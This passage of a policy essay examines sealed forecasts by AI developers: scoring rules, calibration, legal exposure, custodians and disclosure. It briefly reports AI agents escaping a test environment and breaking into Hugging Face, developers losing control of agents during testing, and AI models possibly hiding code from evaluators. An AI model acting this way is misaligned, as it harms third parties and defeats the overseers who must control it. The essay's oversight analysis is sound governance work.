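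Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of these forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This is plausible, but Todd wrote it after seeing the results. Reasons recorded with the forecasts would be better evidence of why they were low.

A forecast can be far too low without being overconfident. The 32% forecast was overconfident only if Todd thought a score like 94% was almost impossible. Todd also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, by December 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026, and if that announcement counts, the forecast scores 0.86. But about one in fourteen 7% forecasts should come true, so a single bad score does not prove overconfidence either.

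An older tournament produced even lower forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI achieved on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If each is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is 0.50 for the experts and 0.77 for the superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

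Some forecasters did overestimate AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, predicted a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published by AI Futures Project, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By October 2026, Todd put the figure at 70–90%, which still made the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

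### What a range can show

If staff give a range as well as a best guess, the record shows how surprised they should be by the result. Suppose two forecasters both guess 32% for a test score, but one gives an 80% range of 25–45% and the other gives 10–95%. If the score is 94%, their best guesses are equally wrong, but only the first forecaster's range excludes the score.

A score for ranges has to reward narrow ones too, or everyone would answer "between 0 and 100%". The interval score does this by adding a penalty for a miss to the width of the range:

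score = width + (2/*α*) × distance by which the result falls outside

where *α* is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2, so each point outside costs 10. With a result of 94%, the first forecaster scores 20 + 10 × 49 = 510 and the second scores 85, where lower is better. With a result of 35%, they score 20 and 85, so the narrow range wins if it is right.

Ranges can reveal overconfidence in a group even before anyone knows the answer. The researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI. On the question of what share of participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and overlapped so little that no possible result could fall within more than half of them. Readers were free to give wider ranges, up to 0 to 100%.

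Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Many gave 80% ranges, and a little over three quarters of those ranges contained the result. The share varied from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for AI companies' revenue, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

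Respondents to the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

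Three of Todd's five ranges contained the result, and the other two were much too low. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse about a quarter of the time. Two of the three successes were provisional when Todd counted them, because they were forecasts for the end of 2026.

### Scoring the 2025 forecasts for AI agents

Apollo Research published its forecasts for AI agents in February 2025, which makes them a useful public test of a formula. The formula predicts a Chatbot Arena rating from the date using a straight line, then predicts a test score from that rating using an S-shaped curve.

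The forecasts covered three tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. The table compares the forecasts for January 2026 with the survey's median forecasts and with the best results that Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025.

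| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Apollo Research's forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon revised to 72% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula's forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. On all three, they were more accurate than a forecast of no change. When Apollo Research tested the method on older data, the typical error was 9.5 points, but some of those tests used forecasts made only about two months ahead.

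For the first two tests, the table uses the forecasts for agents with the best publicly known software and prompts. Apollo Research also predicted 54% and 55% for agents in its own simple set-up, but the published results come from different set-ups, so they cannot be used to score those forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up, compared with 62.2% in the best public one. The RE-Bench comparison is the roughest because Apollo Research's only forecast was based on tests with little optimisation. The result of 1.13 also covers only five of the seven problems.

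Even the forecast is slightly ambiguous, because the paper gives 87% for SWE-bench Verified in its summary and results but 85% in its list of contributions. This hardly matters for an academic paper, but a developer should check for such differences before sealing a record.

None of the January forecasts included a range, but Apollo Research gave 95% ranges for the dates when agents would reach certain scores. These ranges are a more direct test of its confidence.

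- **Cybench, 90%:** The central estimate was December 2026, with a range from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before the range began.
- **RE-Bench, 1.0:** The central estimate was December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed this level by the end of 2025, about a year before the central estimate but inside the range.
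- **SWE-bench Verified, 90%:** The central estimate was March 2026, with a range from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score was still 80.9% at the end of 2025, so agents did not reach 90% before the range began.

If the 5% outside the Cybench range was split evenly, Apollo Research gave a 2.5% chance that agents would reach 90% before April 2026. As a yes-or-no forecast, that scores 0.95, close to the worst possible. The range extended 28 months after the central estimate but only eight months before it. Apollo Research had warned that its forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for models that use more computation on each answer.

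The Cybench result depends on how to count challenges that were not run, which a resolution rule should have covered. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 challenges. If Claude Opus 4.6 had failed the other three, its score would have been 86%, and the forecast would not yet have missed. The January result has a similar problem. Anthropic first reported 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 challenges and later reported 79%, though the forecast of 66% was too low in either case.

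### How many forecasts a developer needs

Three tests are far too few to judge whether a method is overconfident, and a developer's own record will have the same problem at first. Suppose staff give many events an 80% chance, but only 60% of them happen. The number of independent forecasts needed to detect this is roughly

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

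where *p*₀ is the stated probability, 0.8, and *p*₁ is the true frequency, 0.6. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly calling a well-calibrated forecaster overconfident to 5% (a one-sided test), and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a forecaster who really is overconfident. The answer is 28.6, or 29 forecasts. In practice, the developer would conclude that its staff were overconfident if 19 or fewer of the 29 events happened.

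Smaller errors take much longer to find. If the events happened 70% of the time, the developer would need about 109 independent forecasts.

The outcomes of forecasts about one model are correlated, because a model that does unexpectedly well on one test will probably do so on others. With *m* forecasts per model and a correlation of *r* between their outcomes, the developer needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many forecasts as it would if the outcomes were independent. For ten forecasts per model and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so the developer needs about 107 forecasts, or eleven models. At two large models a year, that would take more than five years, by which time many of the original forecasters may have left.

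Asking more questions about each model helps little. With a correlation of 0.3, ten questions provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would provide only as much as 3.3. Adding forecasters doesn't solve this either, because they are all predicting the same outcomes. The survey Epoch AI reviewed collected about 900 ranges, but for only seven results.

### What a developer can learn sooner

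Extreme errors show up quickly. If staff give five independent events a 5% chance each, two or more should happen only about 2% of the time. If two or more do happen in a developer's first record, the developer has good reason to doubt its staff's very low probabilities, although the evidence is weaker if all five events concern the same model. The developer can also use the first record to check whether staff or the formula came closer on each question, and the recall test can give a first indication of how staff's memories have shifted.

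Pooling records across developers gives more evidence each year. Suppose five developers each file ten forecasts per round. If their results were unrelated, three rounds would be enough to detect the gap between 80% and 60%. But developers use similar methods and take similar tests, so one surprise may affect them all. With a correlation of 0.1 between forecasts from different developers, they would need five rounds, compared with eleven for one developer alone.

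The pooled result shows whether the industry is overconfident, but not whether a particular developer is. These records would therefore need to keep each company's numbers separate, unlike the anonymised forecasts discussed under the EU Code, so that each company could compare itself with the rest.

Short-range questions also provide evidence. Staff could predict each month how a training run will score at its next checkpoint, or whether an experiment will beat the current method. If they answered five such questions a month with 80% confidence, and the correlation among each month's results was 0.1, they would have enough forecasts in about eight months. Someone who predicts next month's results well may still be overconfident about next year's model, so the developer should score short-range and long-range forecasts separately.

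Forecasts of 20% can count towards the same total, because a 20% chance that something will happen is an 80% chance that it won't. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas, including mathematics and video. It gives AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If these forecasts are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Including both kinds of task also helps distinguish overconfidence from underestimating AI progress, in which case AI would do more of both kinds than forecast.

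### How scoring affects the forecasters

People who know that someone will score them may change what they write down. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper. If someone believes *p* but writes *q*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report 50% or 90%.

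Other scoring rules that look reasonable can encourage exaggeration. If the developer scored forecasts by the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, someone who thought an event 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering 70% and only 0.30 for answering 100%. Staff who understood the rule would soon claim to be certain of everything they thought more likely than not.

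Offering a prize for the best score can reward overconfidence, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose seven employees each believe that an event is 70% likely, and the one with the best score wins a bonus. An employee who writes 100% while the others write 70% will win if the event happens, so they expect to win seven times out of ten. A developer can avoid this by giving employees feedback on their scores without paying for first place.

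Employees may instead be tempted to hedge. An employee who believes 90% but writes 70% loses only 0.04 on average, which may seem worth it to avoid an embarrassing miss. The calibration table would show this habit in time, because events the employee called 70% likely would happen about 90% of the time.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a dangerous ability appears, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and one of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second forecaster thought the event ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, −ln(*p*) for an event that happens, gives the same forecasts 4.6 and 6.9. It is also proper, but a forecast of 0% that turns out wrong gets an infinitely bad score, so the developer would have to set a minimum probability above zero.

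Neither rule stops forecasters from choosing easy questions. Twenty 99% forecasts that all come true have an almost perfect average score of 0.0001, but they might all concern things that everyone expected. When AI Futures Project graded its scenario, it acknowledged that one correct prediction had been easy because it was already true when the scenario was published. A less candid scorer could have counted it as a success.

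ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, adjusts scores for question difficulty, so forecasters get little credit for a question that everyone answered well. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench converts the adjusted Brier scores to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. A developer may have no other forecasters for its questions about an unreleased model, but it can compare its staff's forecasts with those from the formula or a control group.

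Skipping hard questions doesn't help on ForecastBench either. *The copier line* reports that an AI model must answer 95% of the questions to be ranked, and that the benchmark fills each gap with a forecast of 50%. This works because forecasters decide what to skip before they know the answers. It would not work for sealed forecasts that a company later refuses to open, because the company could hide every forecast that scored worse than 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast. Counting unopened forecasts as failures means giving them a score of 1, the worst possible.

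The developer should also fix the method for combining scores before it seals the record. AI Futures Project got its figure of about 65% by first averaging its predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The project had a sensible reason to prefer the lower figure: seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. But it gave that reason after it had the results, and a company with a reputation to protect might have found an equally sensible reason to choose 84%.

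## Legal exposure, secrecy and custody of the record

An AI developer's lawyers may advise it not to keep an honest record. Suppose staff seal a forecast that gives an 8% chance of the company's AI agents escaping from a test environment and attacking another business. If that happens, the victim's lawyers will want the record, because it shows that the developer had considered this accident and gone ahead anyway.

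### Forecasts as evidence that harm was foreseeable

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose better isolation would cost $20 million and an escape would cause $500 million of damage. At a probability of 8%, the expected loss is $40 million, so skipping the precaution is negligent. At 2%, it is $10 million, and skipping it is reasonable. Few juries do this sum, but it explains why a dated percentage is more useful to a claimant than a general warning about AI.

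California's case against OpenAI shows how a government can use a company's own words to argue that harm was foreseeable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued on 16 November. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

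The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. It also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone, the state also cites OpenAI's published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has been open about what went wrong. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

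The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, not negligence, but a defendant's knowledge can still matter. In 2017, a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use when they knew it was dangerous. The evidence against one of them, Sherwin-Williams, included a company publication from 1900 that described white lead as a poison. An AI developer's forecasts could also turn up as evidence long after the people who wrote them have left.

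However, California's argument doesn't depend on a sealed forecast. A developer that stopped recording forecasts would still have to explain its public warnings, incident reports and emails. Discouraging warnings also carries risk. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a separate case in which the state accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

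### Discovery and legal privilege

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Sealing a forecast does not protect it from discovery. A court can order the company, or a custodian, to hand over the file and its nonce years before the planned opening. The company can ask the judge to restrict the file to the lawyers and experts in the case, but it cannot refuse to produce it on the grounds that it promised to open the record later.

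A public register also helps opponents in a lawsuit identify which documents to request. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A claimant who could see that a company had sealed a forecast on 11 January could demand that specific document. If the company had destroyed the forecast when it should already have expected a lawsuit, a court could impose penalties and, in serious cases, tell the jury to assume that the contents were damaging.

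Legal privilege does not fit forecasts that staff make every quarter for business reasons and intend to publish. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but it does not protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a routine technical forecast does not make it legal advice. A related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Giving the file to an outside custodian can also forfeit the privilege. Even if a company could keep its forecasts privileged, it would probably have to leave them sealed to do so.

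### The record as a defence

Judges and jurors, like Fischhoff's readers in 1975, learn what happened before they decide how likely it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and told others that the city had decided against it and a flood had followed. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was worthwhile, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. Instructions warning jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

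Legal training does not remove hindsight bias. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 American federal magistrate judges an account of a case and told them how an appeal had ended, giving different judges different outcomes. When asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand, the judges tended to choose the one they had been told. In later experiments, the same researchers found that knowing what a police search had found made little difference to judges' rulings on whether the police had good grounds for it. Detailed legal rules may have helped in those rulings, but a jury deciding whether a developer was reasonable has much less to guide it.

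An honest record could therefore help the defendant. If staff had put the chance of an escape at 2% and given sensible reasons, the jury could weigh that forecast against an expert witness who claims, years later, that anyone could have seen it coming. None of these experiments tested whether a dated forecast would change jurors' minds. The forecast would not settle the case, because the usual standard is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and a sincere forecast of 2% is a poor defence if competent people with the same evidence would have said 20%.

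The US federal rules of evidence slightly favour a developer's opponent in court. An opponent can normally use a company's own statement against it, but a company that wants to rely on its own earlier statement may need an exception to the ban on hearsay. One exception covers records that a business makes as a regular practice, so a fixed quarterly schedule would help a developer's forecasts qualify. A forecast that lawyers designed for future litigation might not qualify, because in 1943 the Supreme Court rejected a railway's accident report partly on the ground that it was prepared for litigation.

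The most dangerous record for a company is a forecast of high risk with no response. If staff put the chance of AI agents escaping at 40%, the company should file a dated note of what it did about the risk, such as cutting the agents off from the internet. If it did nothing, the record will, arguably rightly, hurt it in court.

### Competitors and investors

Until the forecast is opened, rivals can learn from the public register only that the company made one, and roughly when. Once it is opened, its contents could be valuable to them. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that expected training dates, computing power and capabilities can give competitors insight into a company's costs and release plans. Trade-secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A custodian should therefore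 sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company may need to remove technical details before the public opening, in which case the custodian can confirm that the full file matches the hash. A better method is to put the technical details in a separate file from the start and include only that file's hash in the record, so that the company can publish the record without them.

Under American securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect. A 40% chance of a capability jump could well be material to a company that earns most of its money from its models. A listed company doesn't have to publish every material fact, but its staff must not trade on one that is still secret, and the company must not disclose one to only some investors. The forecasters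 and the custodian would therefore need the same trading restrictions as other insiders.

A sealed forecast can also contradict what a company tells the market. A 1995 law gives listed companies some protection when their public forecasts turn out wrong, provided the forecast came with meaningful warnings or the investors who sue cannot prove that the company actually knew it was false. If an executive tells investors that the next model will almost certainly be a leap forward, while the median sealed staff forecast puts the chance at 12%, the record would be strong evidence of what the company knew. The law's protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a company about to list its shares has more reason to check its sales pitch against its own forecasts.

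### Choosing a custodian

A custodian has to keep the record safe, keep it confidential until the opening date, and open it even if the developer objects, but no candidate is good at all three.

| Custodian | Independence | Existing access | Power to open without consent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee or trust | Low, since its members are part of the company's governance | Wide | Yes, if the company's rules grant it | The company changes the rules |
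| Outside auditor | Moderate, since the developer chooses it | Whatever the contract allows | Only by contract | The developer replaces it, or its staff also work for rivals |
| Evaluator such as METR | Fairly high, but it needs developers' cooperation | Some internal models and documents | Only by agreement | It protects its access by avoiding conflict |
| Government institute | High, but governments also regulate, buy from and sue developers | Mostly voluntary in the US | Needs a law or agreement | Public-records requests or political pressure |
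| EU AI Office | High, but it enforces the law | Unredacted frameworks under the Code | Confidentiality rules limit it | It uses the forecast for enforcement |

METR has relevant experience from a pilot assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the danger that AI agents inside these companies could act against their instructions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A custodian could make the same kind of statement about an opened forecast. But handling confidential evidence for one report is easier than keeping a file for years and then publishing it against a developer's wishes.

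PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. A government custodian in the United States would start from this framework, but a developer would have to submit its forecast separately, before training starts.

The auditors promised under the White House accord might seem the obvious choice to hold the sealed forecasts. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September 2026 accord as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have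 an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

These auditors could take on the work, but the published commitments do not mention forecasts. The commitments are also voluntary and, as Stan points out, set no date by which the auditors must finish. Each developer would have to add the duty to its auditor's contract. The contract should let the auditor keep its copy if it is dismissed and require it to publish the record on the agreed date. No auditor should hold the only copy. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, destroyed large numbers of Enron documents in 2001 as regulators began to investigate.

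### Splitting the key

A developer can also avoid relying on any single custodian by encrypting the record, giving every custodian a copy, and splitting the key so that opening the record takes, for example, at least two of three custodians. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this way of splitting a key in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the first custodian the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point is not enough to find the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

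If three custodians each had an independent 5% chance of leaking what they held, and each held a readable copy, the chance of a leak would be about 14%. If the key were instead split so that any two custodians could open the record together, two would have to leak, and the chance would fall to about 0.7%. The record would also survive the loss of any one custodian. An auditor, an evaluator and a government institute would be sensible custodians, since they have different reasons to resist pressure.

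Custodians cannot read an encrypted record, so one of them should check it at the developer's office and then watch staff encrypt it.

### Proposals for disclosure

Some researchers want developers to share their expectations before training begins, without waiting for an opening date. Belfield proposes that developers tell the public or trusted bodies, such as their home governments, how capable they expect the model to be and whether it will approach a risk threshold. They would also share the planned dates, computing power and training data. A government could compare these figures, and would have good reason to question a company that planned to use ten times as much computing power as before but forecast almost no improvement.

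*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report on the models they use internally every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. Companies would publish a summary and give the details to regulators and independent evaluators. The reports would cover what the models can do, how much freedom they have and how staff monitor them. California's AI safety law already requires quarterly summaries of a company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's has a similar rule.

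Charnock and colleagues' list covers present models, while Belfield's covers the next one. A regulator that received both could compare what a company expected before training a model with what it had 90 days after first using the model, without waiting for a public launch.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* goes further and recommends reports that compile all the important evidence about risk, including interviews with employees about future capabilities. Outside experts would read the redacted passages and say publicly whether the company had removed key evidence. Anthropic's policy has a somewhat similar provision for outside review of some redacted reports. Redwood Research suggests that the experts should have no financial ties to AI companies, perhaps for the following five years as well, and should show that they can keep secrets. Those would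 be good requirements for a custodian too.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) recommends that developers disclose that they have reached a major new capability, but not how they did it. It suggests that a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. An anonymous announcement would warn the public, but it could not be used to score any company's forecast.

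All of these proposals could make companies less willing to investigate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company that must report unfavourable findings may avoid looking for them. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can be held against them later. But the California suit suggests that companies may respond to that risk by writing as little as possible.

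### Forecasts that trigger regulation

The pressure would be greater if a high forecast could stop a developer's work. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI models as "evaluators", with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months if a developer continued as planned. If the probability passed a threshold, the developer would have to pause until it fell back below the threshold.

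The forecasts would be worded as precisely as a betting contract. Abaluck's example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, if OpenAI releases a future model before June 2028 without stronger safeguards and access to the model contributes substantially to the incident. The evaluators would reveal only their probabilities and keep their explanations in sealed records for the regulator. Abaluck accepts that the best human forecasters still beat AI models when both have similar information, and wants to test the evaluators first on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark scores.

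If developers' own staff made these forecasts, they would have a strong reason to understate the risk, and scoring would hardly deter them. Suppose a forecast of 10% triggers a pause and staff believe the risk is 12%. Writing 9% instead would worsen their expected Brier score by only (0.12 − 0.09)², or 0.0009, while a pause could delay the company by months. Checking calibration would not catch them either, because an outsider using the same test as for the 80% forecasts would need about 616 independent forecasts to tell 9% from 12%.

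Abaluck's design removes this temptation by taking the forecast away from the developer, but the developer can still hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck recommends auditing what the evaluators receive and escalating penalties for concealment, up to criminal charges. AI models might also hide code from the evaluators, and Abaluck doubts that anyone could entirely prevent this.

A simpler solution is to seal staff forecasts until the results are known. If nobody outside can read a forecast before then, it cannot trigger a pause, so staff have no regulatory reason to distort it, but outsiders also get no advance warning from it. A developer could provide for both learning and warning by sealing its staff's forecasts and leaving outsiders to make the ones that trigger regulation. The regulator would have to promise not to open the sealed forecasts early, and staff would have to believe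 that promise.

Forecasters would still have a reason to shade their predictions if these could be used in court, so legal protection for candid forecasts is worth considering, and it has partial precedents. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in aviation, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use them to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals share analyses of medical errors with special safety organisations without making them available to people who sue, though patients can still get their ordinary medical records. California's AI law bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

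A similar rule for AI could stop claimants from using a sealed probability to prove negligence, provided the developer sealed it on time and opened it on schedule. The rule should not cover test results, incident reports or emails, or companies would move their most damaging facts into the forecast file. Even under this narrow rule, someone harmed by a model might lose the clearest evidence that its maker foresaw the danger, although the forecasts might not exist without the protection.
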